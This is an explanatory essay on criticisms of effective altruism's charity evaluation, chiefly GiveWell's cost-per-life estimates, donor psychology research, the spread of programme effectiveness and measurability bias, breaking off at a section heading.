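# Critiques of how effective altruism judges and compares charities

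## GiveWell and the idea of giving by evidence

Effective altruism is a set of ideas and a movement whose followers try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good, and then act on the answer. Its best-known practical product is a short list of recommended charity programmes, many in global health, with an estimate of how much each achieves per dollar. Many effective altruists who give to the world's poor get that list from GiveWell, an American nonprofit that researches programmes, publishes its reasoning and directs donors' money. Economists, philosophers, aid workers and other effective altruists have disputed nearly every step in GiveWell's estimates.

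The moral case for such giving usually starts with the philosopher Peter Singer. He imagines a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and can save the child but would ruin their clothes. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by must save the child. Singer argues that a person with money to spare is in much the same position when a child in another country is dying of a preventable disease, because distance makes no moral difference. The Life You Can Save's *The Drowning Child Thought Experiment* describes this argument as the one that drives the organisation, which Singer founded to promote giving. The argument gives people a reason to donate but doesn't help them choose a recipient. Effective altruism adds that donors should compare charities and give where the money helps most, even if another cause is closer to home or more moving. Donors can follow that advice only if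 someone has compared the charities.

In the mid-2000s, eight friends who worked in finance tried to choose charities by evidence in their spare time. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, they found that charities rarely published useful information about whether their work succeeded, and the private foundations they asked for help refused to share what they knew. In 2007, two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and started GiveWell as a full-time project. They meant to publish everything and hoped donors who followed the research would create a market in which charities competed on results instead of marketing.

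Donors who checked a charity at all in those years mostly looked at its overhead ratio, the share of spending that goes to administration and fundraising. GiveWell's *The worst way to pick a charity* (2009) likened this to choosing a doctor by the percentage of revenue spent on medicine. Charities largely define and report the ratio themselves, and the pressure to keep it low discourages spending that would improve their work. More basically, a charity can spend 95 cents of every dollar on a programme that achieves nothing. The heads of GuideStar, Charity Navigator and the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, three organisations that inform donors about American nonprofits, later agreed in an open letter that overhead "is a poor measure of a charity's performance", a passage quoted in Giving What We Can's *The worst way of picking the worst charities*. Even after the letter, IZA World of Labor's *Are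 overhead costs a good guide for charitable giving?* describes the ratio as the metric people use most often to rank charities, and notes that donors avoid high overheads even where these bear no relation to effectiveness.

### What a dollar achieves

GiveWell instead asks what changes because of a donation. The answer depends on the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the programme or the donation. Most children who receive a mosquito net would have survived anyway, so the number of nets handed out is not the number of lives saved. The charity New Incentives pays caregivers in northern Nigeria to bring babies in for routine vaccines. GiveWell estimates that this costs about $146 for each infant vaccinated who would otherwise have gone without. That figure may seem high for a vaccination because it also covers payments to families who would have come to the clinic anyway.

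Researchers can't observe the same village both with and without nets. The nearest substitute is a *randomised controlled trial*, in which they assign a programme to some people or villages by chance and compare them with the rest. The two groups should then be alike apart from chance differences, so researchers can attribute a later difference in deaths to the programme.

A *marginal donation* is the next money a programme receives, and it may save fewer lives per dollar than the programme's average. GiveWell (2021) illustrates this with an invented case. The Against Malaria Foundation, which funds mosquito nets, could spend $1 million where malaria is worst and save 200 lives, at $5,000 each. It could spend a further $2 million in areas with less malaria and save 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average cost over the $3 million is about $6,700 per life, but someone who gives after the first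 million has arrived pays $8,000 per life.

A *cost-effectiveness estimate* combines all this into a figure for how much good a programme does per dollar. The figure is calculated using both arithmetic and judgment, because no one can directly observe which children the nets saved.

Critics have raised a different objection to each stage of an evaluation. GiveWell first screens ideas. In the year to January 2026 it opened more than 200 formal investigations and approved 131 grants, and critics suspect that such screening favours programmes whose effects are easy to measure. Researchers then apply trial results to new places, where the programme may work less well. To turn an effect into a cost per outcome, they must guess what governments and other donors would have done otherwise. They compare outcomes such as a death averted and a doubled income using numbers called moral weights, and people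 disagree about the numbers and about whose values should set them. Ranking programmes by uncertain estimates tends to put overestimated ones at the top. Finally, two to three years after some grants, GiveWell checks its own work by comparing its forecast with what it now thinks happened.

### Why a $6 net does not save a life for $6

The figures most donors see are for GiveWell's Top Charities, a short list of programmes with strong evidence and a high likelihood of substantial impact. *Our Top Charities* currently lists four programmes. Its costs are averages over grants made from 2022 to 2024, and GiveWell rounds the cost per life saved up to the nearest $500.

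| Programme | Organisation | Cost of delivery | Estimated cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements for children under five | Helen Keller Intl | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
| Preventive malaria medicine in the high season | Malaria Consortium | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for infant vaccination | New Incentives | $146 per additional infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
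| Insecticide-treated nets | Against Malaria Foundation | $6 per net | $5,500 |

The gap between the last two columns surprises people, partly because fundraisers have taught them to expect something different. Founders Pledge's *Why saving lives is complicated* describes campaigns that claimed the price of a coffee could save a life. GiveWell (2017) reprints a passage in which Singer disputes the claim by the charity Nothing But Nets that a $10 net saves a life and $100 saves ten. The economist Jeffrey Sachs had estimated that a hundred nets save one child a year over the five years a net lasts, which works out at $200 per life. Singer added that even this figure was unreliable, because no one knew how many of the nets people actually slept under.

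GiveWell's own calculation has more steps. In an older worked example, GiveWell (2021) estimated what $4,500 achieved in Guinea as part of a $7.2 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2020. The money delivered 1,001 nets at about $4.50 each. Some households never hang their nets, so GiveWell assumed that 79%, or 795 nets, were in use. With 1.8 people under each net, they protected 1,431 people. About 12 people in a group of that size would die each year from any cause. Based on the trials, the nets would cut that to about 11.4, averting 0.6 deaths a year. An average net gives protection for 2.1 years, which brings the total to 1.3 deaths averted. GiveWell then lowered this to one because other funders would probably move some of their own money out of nets once this grant arrived.

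So it took roughly a thousand nets to save one life. The estimate multiplies the steps together, so an error in any of them carries through to the result. If people had used 60% of the nets instead of 79%, the same calculation would give a cost of about $5,900 per life saved.

The calculation for preventive malaria medicine has the same structure but starts from a different death rate. GiveWell (2024) estimated the effect of $3,000 given to Malaria Consortium for work in Nigeria. The money paid for 2,189 monthly courses, enough to protect 498 children through the high season. GiveWell expected 4.1 malaria deaths a year among these children and the older children around them, whom it included because treating the under-fives also slows transmission. About 70% of the deaths, or 2.9, would fall in the season when the medicine works, and the medicine would prevent 46% of those. This again gives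 1.3 lives saved, which the adjustment for other funders reduces to one. In both examples, that adjustment removes nearly a quarter of the benefit, and it rests on a judgment about how other institutions behave, not on a trial.

Advertised and estimated costs differ partly because they include different expenses. The Against Malaria Foundation still tells donors in *Closing the malaria gap* that every $2 buys a net. GiveWell's $6 estimate is the cost of getting a net to a household, including planning, management and distribution.

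Costs also vary a good deal within a single charity, which the averages hide. In March 2024 GiveWell made two grants to Malaria Consortium for the same medicine. In Borno, a state in Nigeria, it expected treatment to cost $6 per child and saving a life to cost about $3,500. In Togo the figures were $12 and $6,500. The $3,000 difference in cost per life saved is larger than the $2,000 difference between the lowest and highest averages in the table. GiveWell tells donors not to treat the charity with the lowest average as the best one, since it may not be able to spend more money equally well.

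### How much weight GiveWell puts on its own numbers

GiveWell itself acknowledges this uncertainty. It calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and writes that the estimates "should not be taken literally". It gives several reasons. The studies it relies on probably involved unusually well-run programmes in unusually suitable places. Its main models cover direct and easily measured effects, and it uses cruder percentage adjustments for others, such as drug resistance. Data on how common a disease is in a given district can be poor. Several inputs are value judgments on which reasonable donors might differ.

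GiveWell learned some of this caution from relying on other people's estimates. In its early years it drew largely on those in *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a standard reference work in global health. In 2011 it examined one of them closely and found errors that had thrown the published figure off by a factor of about 100. Since then it has built its own models for the grants it considers.

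GiveWell expects its cost-effectiveness models only to separate programmes that differ greatly and to make its researchers think through the relevant questions. When two estimates are close, it considers other factors, such as an organisation's track record. GiveWell already publishes the uncertainty in its numbers, so critics who show only that the numbers are uncertain add nothing new. A more damaging criticism would be that the errors lean in one direction, or are large enough to change which programmes get money. Critics can also fairly point out that the page written for donors gives each cost per life saved as a single figure, and that a figure like $3,500 is repeated much more widely than the warning attached to it.

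### The funding bar and the money behind it

GiveWell decides what to fund by comparing each programme with a *benchmark*, the value per dollar of giving cash to very poor people to raise their consumption. It does not use cost per life saved for these decisions, because some programmes mainly raise incomes or prevent illness. A grant must normally reach a set multiple of the benchmark, called the *funding bar*. GiveWell set the bar at 8 times the benchmark in November 2025 and had lowered it to 6 times by May 2026.

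GiveWell sets its bar at the level where it expects to be able to fund everything it finds above it, so the bar drops when more money is coming in. The lower bar does not reflect a new view of the evidence. Most grants are well above it, and GiveWell estimated that the average dollar it granted in 2025 did about 16 times as much good as the benchmark.

GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* records $616 million raised in the year to January 2026 and $427 million directed to programmes, on behalf of more than 35,000 donors. (GiveWell's earlier figure of $418 million excludes donations earmarked for particular charities.) GiveWell expects the programmes it funded that year to save about 86,000 lives. It expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, and aims to grant at least $2.5 billion for malaria alone from 2027 through 2032. Gavi, the international alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries,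 has announced up to $214 million from GiveWell for its malaria vaccine programme, half as much as GiveWell directed to all its grantees in 2025.

GiveWell's Top Charities received about three quarters of the money it directed in 2024 and 29% in 2025, the first year in which most of it went elsewhere. GiveWell attributes the drop to what those charities needed that year, not to a lower opinion of them. But in November 2026 it also recommended only its broader All Grants Fund, after three years of inviting donors to choose among three funds. The well-known range of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved now applies to only a minority of the money GiveWell directs.

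Much of the growth comes from Coefficient Giving, which began inside GiveWell as the Open Philanthropy Project and became independent in 2017. It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Reid (2026) announced on 30 November, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, that the two organisations have promised $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations over the three years from 2026. Reid acknowledges that more funding lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness of the grants. Coefficient Giving also makes its own global health grants, and puts its cost-effectiveness bar for them at roughly 4.5 times the benchmark in GiveWell's units.

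Other organisations advise donors in a similar way. The Life You Can Save recommends a longer list of charities that covers education and livelihoods as well as health, and directed $20 million in 2025. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give away part of their wealth. Charity Navigator, once a leading source of overhead figures, now publishes a list of cost-effective charities. Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge a share of their income, and assesses charity evaluators instead of charities. It currently channels money from its global health fund through GiveWell, so a mistake in GiveWell's method can misdirect donors who have never read its research.

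## How donors compare charities and how much charities differ

Most people choose charities without help from GiveWell or any other evaluator. When psychologists surveyed 168 Americans online, only 17 said they had heard of GiveWell. In *The many obstacles to effective giving*, Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020) found that donors held mistaken beliefs about overhead costs, disaster relief and local charities, and gave less effectively because of them. Some donors also cared more about other things, such as a particular cause, than about effectiveness.

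A good story can raise a lot of money. *Does Your Charity Actually Help?*, written by amarcusdavis for the research group Rethink Priorities, describes the PlayPump, a merry-go-round meant to pump clean water for African villages while children played on it. Donors committed more than $60 million before anyone had rigorously tested it. The pump was expensive, and it took hours of play to produce enough water, so village women often ended up pushing it themselves.

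Ratings also sway donors, mainly when they know little else about a charity. The economist Baris Yörük studied Charity Navigator's star ratings of otherwise similar charities. He found that an extra star raised donations by 19.5% for relatively unknown charities and made no difference to better-known ones (reported in Karlan and Wood, 2014, *The Effect of Effectiveness*). At that time the stars mostly reflected finances and governance, so donors were responding to a rating that included little about results.

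### Overhead against lives saved

Anyone can judge an overhead ratio, which is its one real advantage over any measure of results. A donor can see that 5% spent on administration is low and 60% is high, because percentages run from 0 to 100. Few donors know whether five lives saved per $1,000 is good. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (2014), Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues proposed that people give a feature more weight simply because it is easy to judge, and tested the idea on 94 Americans.

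Participants saw one or both of two invented charities and said how much they would give, up to $500. Charity A spent $600 of every $1,000 on administration and saved five lives with the rest. Charity B spent less on administration but saved fewer than half as many lives. Among people who saw only one charity, the average offer was $254 for B and $156 for A. People who saw both favored A instead, offering an average of $310 to A and $102 to B.

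A second experiment, with 201 people, tested whether donors dislike overhead in itself or only take it as a sign of poor results. Three charities each saved five lives per $1,000 but had different overheads. A weaker charity saved two lives and had an overhead of 5%.

| Overhead of the charity saving five lives | Average gift when seen alone | Average gift beside the weaker charity | Average gift to the weaker charity |
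|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $284 | $358 | $60 |
| 30% | $192 | $294 | $143 |
| 90% | $117 | $241 | $161 |

Seen alone, the weaker charity attracted $316, statistically indistinguishable from the $284 for a charity that saved more than twice as many lives with the same overhead. Participants seem to have ignored the number of lives saved until they could compare it with another charity's. Even with a comparison, overhead still mattered to them. The stronger charity's lead shrank from $298 to $80 as its overhead rose, and the $80 lead fell just short of statistical significance. Some donors apparently value low overhead for its own sake.

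Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, repeated the first experiment, found the same pattern and extended it to animal charities. But the gifts in the original experiments were hypothetical, and participants were told the number of lives saved as a plain fact. An evaluator's list provides that number and a second charity for comparison, both of which an ordinary appeal lacks.

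### Whether evidence changes what people give

Donors have little reason to compare charities if they think all of them are about equally good. The Happier Lives Institute compares charities by their effect on people's life satisfaction. Its *Living review of WELLBY cost-effectiveness analyses* cites research in which people guessed that the best charities helping the global poor were only about 1.5 times as effective as an average one. The researchers asked how much money an average charity would need to save as many lives as the best could save with $1,000. The median answer was $1,500 among 168 Americans and $2,000 among 200 people on the Oxford University campus.

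People involved in effective altruism gave much higher ratios, with a median of 50 among 861 respondents. Among 45 specialists in fields such as health economics and charity evaluation, the median was 100, and three quarters put the ratio at 14 or more. The Americans also greatly underestimated the cost of saving a life. Their median guesses were $100 for the best charity and $150 for an average one, while GiveWell's estimates for its Top Charities start at $3,500.

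The same researchers then asked 423 people to divide an imaginary $100 between a highly effective charity and an average one. They could give the whole sum to the better charity or split it $60 to $40. Among those told that the better charity was 1.5 times as effective, 38% gave it everything, about the same as among people who were told nothing. When people were told it was 100 times as effective, the share rose to 56%, but the other 44% still gave $40 to the average charity.

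Karlan and Wood ran an experiment on real donations with Freedom from Hunger, an American nonprofit that supports small-loan programmes in poor countries. They sent 34,673 letters to 21,643 of its past donors in 2007 and 2008. In the first mailing, some letters contained an insert about Sebastiana, a widow in the Andes with nine children who had received a $64 loan and business training. One version ended by thanking donors and describing her hope of buying a little land. The other ended instead with research in Peru, which found that women who received both loans and training earned higher profits than women who received only loans. The second mailing added that profits were 16% higher overall and 27% higher in bad months, and that medicine uses the same kind of trial.

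On average, the evidence made no detectable difference to how many people gave or how much. The researchers also looked at frequent donors, whom they thought more likely to open the envelope. Frequent donors who had previously given $100 or more gave about $13 more when the letter included evidence, compared with an average of about $92. Those who had given smaller sums were 1.4 percentage points less likely to give, from a base of 27.5%.

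Karlan and Wood attribute the split to two motives. Some donors care how much good their money does, and give more when they learn that it does more. Others mostly enjoy the act of giving. Even a small gift is enough for that, and a paragraph of statistics may spoil the feeling. They point out that 64 of the donations were for exactly one dollar, and a gift that small can cost more to process than it brings in. But the data can't rule out that large donors are also richer, better educated or more attentive readers.

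The evidence that large and small donors respond differently is weak. In the full sample, neither group changed its behaviour by a statistically significant amount. J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, a summary from a research centre known for randomised trials, reports that evidence of effectiveness made large donors more likely to give. Among frequent large donors, the increase was 2.2 percentage points with a standard error of 1.9, so it could easily be chance. The increase in the amount they gave is better supported.

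The letters also tested something narrower than GiveWell's approach, because they offered evidence that one programme worked without comparing it to others. A 16% rise in profits is as hard to judge alone as five lives per $1,000. Donors who ignore a trial result might still respond to a comparison.

In 2025 researchers at the Happier Lives Institute published estimates that some charities do hundreds of times as much good per dollar as others. The institute's *One year on* (2026) reports that its author had assumed people who saw these estimates would quickly change how they gave, but they didn't. This is one organisation's impression, without a comparison group, but it fits the results of the mailing test better than those for hypothetical gifts.

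### The case that charities differ enormously

Vetting charities is worthwhile only if the good ones are much better than what a donor would otherwise choose. The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known argument that they are, in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013). He first compares two ways to spend money on blindness. Training a guide dog and its owner in the United States costs about $40,000, while surgery for trachoma, an eye infection, costs less than $20 per patient cured in Africa. The money for one dog could cure more than 2,000 people, so anyone who thinks all these people matter equally should prefer the surgery.

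Ord compares programmes for different illnesses using the *disability-adjusted life year*, or DALY, which counts years lost to early death plus years lived with a disability, weighted by its severity. Deafness has a weight of 0.333, so someone who is deaf for ten years and then dies five years early loses 5 + (10 × 0.333), or 8.33 DALYs. Ord took estimates for 108 health programmes from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a reference work GiveWell once relied on. They ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. The best programme was 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. If a funder divided money equally among all 108, the top fifth would produce 80% of the benefit.

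Ord concludes that ignoring cost-effectiveness can waste 99% of a health budget's potential, and that this is a moral failure because people die as a result. He expects this to hold under any plausible ethical theory, since all of them give some weight to consequences. He thinks reasonable disagreement about the disability weights would change a DALY figure by a factor of two at most, which hardly matters when programmes differ by a factor of 100.

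That argument depends on the gaps being as large as the data suggest. Ord accepts that the estimates may exaggerate them, but replies that if the best programme were ten times worse than it looked and the worst ten times better, the best would still be 150 times better than the worst. But few donors would have picked the worst programme, a treatment for an AIDS-related cancer. If the best programme is ten times worse than it looks and the median is accurate, the best is only 6 times better than the median, not 60.

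The top of the list was especially open to doubt. Two years earlier, GiveWell had found a hundredfold error in this reference work's estimate for deworming, which was at or near the top. Dividing that estimate of roughly 300 DALYs per $1,000 by 100 leaves about 3, which is below the median.

A single bad entry doesn't refute the general pattern, and later data mostly show the same pattern. *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, collected other sets of estimates and compared the top 2.5% of programmes in each with the rest.

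| Programmes compared | Top 2.5% against the median | Top 2.5% against the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health in poorer countries (Ord's source, 2006) | 52 times | 11 times |
| Health in poorer countries (third edition of the same work) | 38 times | 10 times |
| Public health in the UK | 120 times | 15 times |
| US social policies with positive effects | 68 times | 16 times |
| Education in low- and middle-income countries | 220 times | 20 times |
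| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 18 times | 8 times |
| Education in the UK | 2.3 times | 2.2 times |

The median is the right comparison for a donor whose current choice is typical. The mean is fairer for a donor who picks at random, because that donor will sometimes choose an excellent programme. In most of these sets the mean is several times higher than the median. The figures in the second column are also limited, because even if the top 2.5% of programmes did all the good and the others none, their average would be only 40 times the mean, though the single best programme could exceed that.

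### How much of the spread is real

Some of the measured spread is error. A programme can top a list because it is good or because its estimate happened to be too high, so the top programmes tend to look worse when someone measures them again. The UK education figures have by far the smallest spread in the table, possibly because they mostly combine the results of several studies, which reduces noise. But the set is also small and covers similar programmes, which could explain the small spread too.

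The size of the correction depends heavily on how accurate the estimates are. 80,000 Hours cites a calculation by the researcher Greg Lewis, in which the top programmes are about half as good as they look if the estimates have a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, and 50 times worse than they look if the correlation is 0.5. Nobody knows the correct figure for the global health data, though 80,000 Hours expects it to be well below 0.9.

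In the 2006 data, mosquito nets averted 90 DALYs per $1,000. By 2022, GiveWell's estimate of just under $5,000 per life saved in some countries implied about 6 DALYs per $1,000, if a life saved counts as 30 DALYs. Other funders had taken some of the best opportunities in the meantime, but 80,000 Hours attributes most of this 15-fold drop to error in the original estimate. Nets were still among GiveWell's best options. If the weaker programmes were overestimated by the same factor, the ratios between programmes would be unchanged, but nobody has rechecked the whole list.

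Other considerations suggest the true spread is wider than the data show. Researchers tend to study programmes that already look promising, so many hopeless ones never enter the comparison. The same bed net can also do much more good in one country than in another, because malaria kills people in Burkina Faso at about five times the rate in Kenya and 50 times the rate in India.

80,000 Hours guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable programmes in a field are actually 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, probably nearer 3. The specialists' median estimate was far higher, at 100, but they were judging the single best charity, and many may have taken "average" to mean the median. They may also have been thinking of published estimates like Ord's, in which case their answers are not independent evidence. The public's guess of 1.5 looks too low by either estimate, but the experiments don't show that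 the true ratio is 100.

### From programmes to charities

All these figures describe types of programme, whereas a donor gives to an organisation. Giving What We Can's *A discussion of the data on cost-effectiveness comparisons* accepts that a programme's figure cannot be used as the charity's. A charity has costs that a programme estimate may leave out. The data also give averages, not the effect of a marginal donation. Childhood vaccination was among the best programmes in the data, but the Gates Foundation and aid agencies already fund nearly all of it. A large charity that runs dozens of programmes of mixed quality will probably also be closer to the middle of the range than its best programme is.

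In *Giving to others*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Plant, McGuire and colleagues (2025) tried to measure charities directly in *WELLBYs*. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The best charities in the sample produced hundreds of times as many WELLBYs per dollar as others. But Plant and colleagues found no published evaluations of large, well-known charities, which many donors would otherwise support. Their result is therefore evidence that evaluated charities differ widely, but it doesn't show how much better the best of them are than well-known charities.

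The largest multiples come from moving money between countries or causes. In the data that 80,000 Hours collected, even the top 2.5% of British public health programmes bought fewer healthy years per pound than the average programme in poorer countries. Ord's guide dog example also relies on moving money between countries, and he concedes that few health budgets allow this. Private donors, however, can do it freely. Giving What We Can tells them that many could "easily 100x" their impact, and defends the number partly by arguing that they can switch causes.

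A donor who supports a guide dog charity could plausibly do a hundred times as much good by funding health care in a poor country. They don't need a precise ranking to see this. For a donor already giving to global health, the likely gain from choosing carefully is closer to 3 to 10 times. Even a threefold gain would make a $1,000 gift as useful as $3,000 given at random. But an evaluator has to be fairly accurate to achieve that gain, because errors as large as those found in the estimates for nets and deworming could eliminate it.

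### Judging the evaluator

A donor who relies on a charity evaluator still has to judge the evaluator, which is hardly easier than judging charities. Giving What We Can has tried to evaluate the evaluators for donors since 2023. Before that, it chose among them by reputation and by whether their stated approach suited its donors. It says that more than a dozen organisations now evaluate charities or make grants with a focus on impact, and that they sometimes disagree. It advises against using Charity Navigator or GuideStar to find where a donation will do the most good, because comparing impact is not their main purpose.

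Its researchers first ask an evaluator for information and identify the questions that will determine their decision. They share these questions with the evaluator, investigate them, and publish their reasons. They want to know whether a donor can rely on the evaluator's process, so a negative verdict doesn't mean the recommended charities are bad.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024) evaluates Founders Pledge's global health fund, which aimed for grants at least ten times as cost-effective as giving cash. The researchers found errors and poorly justified guesses in some of the fund's calculations, large enough that the grants' true cost-effectiveness might fall below that level. The fund's senior researcher had also just left, and the researchers thought its internal review was too weak to ensure that the quality of its work would hold. They did not recommend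 the fund, but acknowledged that it might be as good as GiveWell's.

*GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024) accepted the grants programme of Animal Charity Evaluators, which also recommends animal charities, but not its charity recommendations. This was partly because the recommendations were based on what organisations were already doing and gave too little weight to what a marginal donation would fund. In a reply posted with the evaluations, Animal Charity Evaluators said the previous year's criticism had prompted changes to the grants programme. Outside scrutiny appears to have improved the evaluator, at least by GWWC's standards.

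GiveWell passed Giving What We Can's evaluations in 2023 and 2025. *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) covers GiveWell's work on vitamin A supplements and on two other grants. The researchers found that GiveWell checked its inputs carefully and used outside experts well, but they wanted it to justify its subjective inputs better and make its grant evaluations easier to follow.

Giving What We Can's researchers turned down the Happier Lives Institute in the same round, calling the decision unusually difficult. The institute had rated its own top charities above the Against Malaria Foundation. When the researchers reran the institute's 2022 analysis of the foundation using assumptions from the institute's later evaluation of a malnutrition charity, the foundation scored about the same as the institute's top charities. In its reply to *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), the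 institute agreed that it should resolve the inconsistency, but argued that the new result was premature because hardly anyone has directly measured how malaria prevention affects life satisfaction.

GiveWell therefore remains the only evaluator that Giving What We Can relies on for global health. This is only limited evidence that GiveWell's work is sound. Giving What We Can spent about 10 working days on each evaluator in its first two rounds of reviews and 20 in 2025, including planning and correspondence. It acknowledges that in 2023 it had conflicts of interest in many cases, little in-house specialist knowledge and incomplete access to information. The 2025 review examined three pieces of GiveWell's work, though GiveWell approves more than a hundred grants a year. A review of that size can catch careless calculations, as it did at Founders Pledge. It is less likely to catch a mistake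 that GiveWell and Giving What We Can share, because other global health evaluators must show that they are as good as GiveWell.

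## What the demand for strong evidence leaves out

Charity evaluators could easily all make the same mistake of overlooking work whose effects are hard to measure. GiveWell can only compare programmes its researchers have chosen to study. If they drop a good programme early for lack of evidence, it won't appear in any ranking and few people will notice. Critics think this happens regularly, and mostly to political campaigns, law reform and efforts to build better institutions.

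### What a programme must show

Until 2022, GiveWell chose its Top Charities by four criteria: evidence that a programme works, cost-effectiveness, room for more funding and transparency. GiveWell's *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option* (2022) kept these and added four narrower conditions:

- GiveWell has already given the programme at least $10 million in one grant, or $20 million in several, and has supported it for at least a year.
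- GiveWell sees a high likelihood of significant impact, as opposed to a small chance of an enormous one.
- The case for funding rests mainly on the good the programme does directly, and only secondarily on what GiveWell would learn from it.
- The programme can use more money at or above the funding bar.

These conditions led GiveWell to drop some programmes that it still thought exceptionally strong. It took deworming off the list because the benefits were too uncertain. It also removed GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, because it thought its other options did ten times as much good per dollar. Public health advocacy could not qualify either, since a campaign may well achieve nothing. GiveWell said its opinion of the programmes it dropped had not changed, and it expected to keep funding deworming from other money.

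Under the $10 million condition, a new programme can't join the list until GiveWell has already backed it heavily. GiveWell reasons that it will have analysed such a programme thoroughly, and that after a year of support it is less likely to learn something that overturns its estimate. The condition makes sense for donors who want confidence, but it also keeps the list short and slow to change.

The same announcement introduced the All Grants Fund, which can support anything that meets the funding bar, including the Top Charities. In *All Grants Fund*, GiveWell tells donors that some of the fund's grants are "substantially more uncertain, experimental, or less likely to achieve their expected impact". GiveWell is most sure about the Top Charities, but it sometimes expects a less certain grant to do more good. In 2022 it thought that a grant to screen pregnant women for syphilis might do 35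 times as much good per dollar as giving cash, compared with about 10 times for filling the unfunded needs of its Top Charities.

### How measurability bias is supposed to work

Critics note that a randomised trial requires hundreds or thousands of people or villages, a programme that researchers can give to some and withhold from others, and an effect that shows up fairly soon. Mosquito nets meet these requirements. But Lechterman (2020) points out in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* that nobody can randomly assign citizens to countries with different public health systems, or some of the world's poor to different trade rules. Researchers have to study such things in other ways, and can't be as confident in the results.

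Evaluators also prefer evidence from trials. Lechterman notes that in 2018 all of GiveWell's top recommendations relied largely on trials. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* (2017), calls the result *observational bias* and describes two ways it can develop. Evaluators reasonably begin with fields that have good data, such as public health, but may become so absorbed in them that they keep postponing work on others. They may also get used to a standard of proof that other fields can't meet. A campaigning organisation that doesn't meet it then looks ineffective, and may lose its reputation as well as funding.

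Critics accuse evaluators of *measurability bias*, a tendency to favour programmes because their effects are easy to measure. They argue that this leads evaluators to pass over campaigns, legal reform and institution building, whether or not these do more good. Even if they are right, donors lose a lot only if some of the neglected work is better than providing bed nets and vitamin supplements, and the critics need a separate argument to show that it is.

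Gabriel also criticises *quantification bias*, which affects programmes that evaluators do study. Suppose condoms prevent far more harm from HIV per dollar than drugs for people who already have the virus. A donor can fund a national plan that spends everything on condoms, or one that puts 10% into treatment. The first plan saves more lives, yet most governments and populations affected by HIV have rejected plans that leave the sick untreated. Gabriel suggests that people value living in a society where they can hope for treatment if they fall ill, which a count of healthy years doesn't include.

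In another of his examples, villagers can have contractors install a water system or build a slightly worse one themselves. An evaluator who checks the pipes on the day the work finishes would rate the contractors' system higher. But villagers may take better care of a system they built, and they will have learned skills they can use again. An evaluator could count both benefits, but only by coming back years later.

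### What ratings did to animal advocacy

The philosopher Alice Crary argues in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) that the bias has already changed animal advocacy. Effective altruists brought the field a lot of new money, and evaluators that Crary calls king-makers, such as Animal Charity Evaluators, helped decide who got it. By her account, organisations rated as ineffective lost funding, and others changed their missions to suit the measures. She adds that many advocates kept their objections quiet for fear of offending funders.

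Crary's most concrete evidence is Animal Charity Evaluators' ratings for 2019. The evaluator gave its two highest ratings to nine organisations, at least eight of which focused on farmed animals. Six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and only two concentrated on changing the food system. The evaluator said it was more confident in its assessments of the short-term effects of welfare reforms than in those of the long-term effects of systemic change. Crary fears that such reforms leave the industry's political position unquestioned and may even strengthen it.

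That explanation is close to an admission of measurability bias. But it doesn't show that the two kinds of work were equally good, and welfare reforms may have deserved their lead. No one can tell from a list of winners how much money other groups lost. Crary's account of pressure on charities is plausible, but outsiders can hardly check it if many advocates are afraid to speak.

### The argument from economic growth

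Critics usually point to the size of the gains from reform to show that donors are missing something better. Gabriel cites estimates that trade protection costs the poorest countries about $100 billion a year and illicit financial flows another $25 billion. Lechterman cites a figure of $64 billion for private donations from rich countries to developing ones in 2014. Lechterman also mentions China's agricultural reforms, now credited with lifting 800 million people out of poverty since the early 1980s. But the Chinese government carried out those reforms itself, so they show the value of good policy but give little evidence about whether a donor could have brought it about.

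Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead, two researchers in the effective altruism movement, made a well-known version of this case in *Growth and the case against randomista development* (2020). ("Randomistas" are economists who favour randomised trials.) Hillebrandt and Halstead argue that research and advocacy for economic growth in poorer countries plausibly does more good per dollar than the programmes that trials can test, because growth has caused most of the reduction in poverty, policy affects growth, and outsiders can sometimes affect policy. They estimate that about four person-years of research would find giving opportunities substantially better than GiveWell's, and complain that effective altruists have paid the question too little attention.

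An invented example shows the appeal of this argument and its weak point. Suppose a $10 million effort in a country of 50 million people has some chance of raising growth by one percentage point a year for a decade. If the average income is $1,000, success would leave each person about $100 a year better off, or $5 billion a year in total. With a 1 in 100 chance of success, the expected gain is $50 million for every year that incomes stay higher, which is five times the cost. With a 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected gain is $500,000 a year, and incomes would have to stay higher for 20 years to match the immediate benefit of handing out the $10 million in cash.

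No trial can show which of these chances is closer to the truth. Economists still disagree about which policies cause growth, let alone how often a donor can persuade a government to adopt them. Comparing the options in dollars also somewhat overstates the benefit of growth, because much of the extra income would go to people who are better off than those who receive cash from charities. The argument is still a reason to investigate, but it can't justify moving money away from nets because nobody knows the probability of success.

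### Why weak evidence lowers expectations

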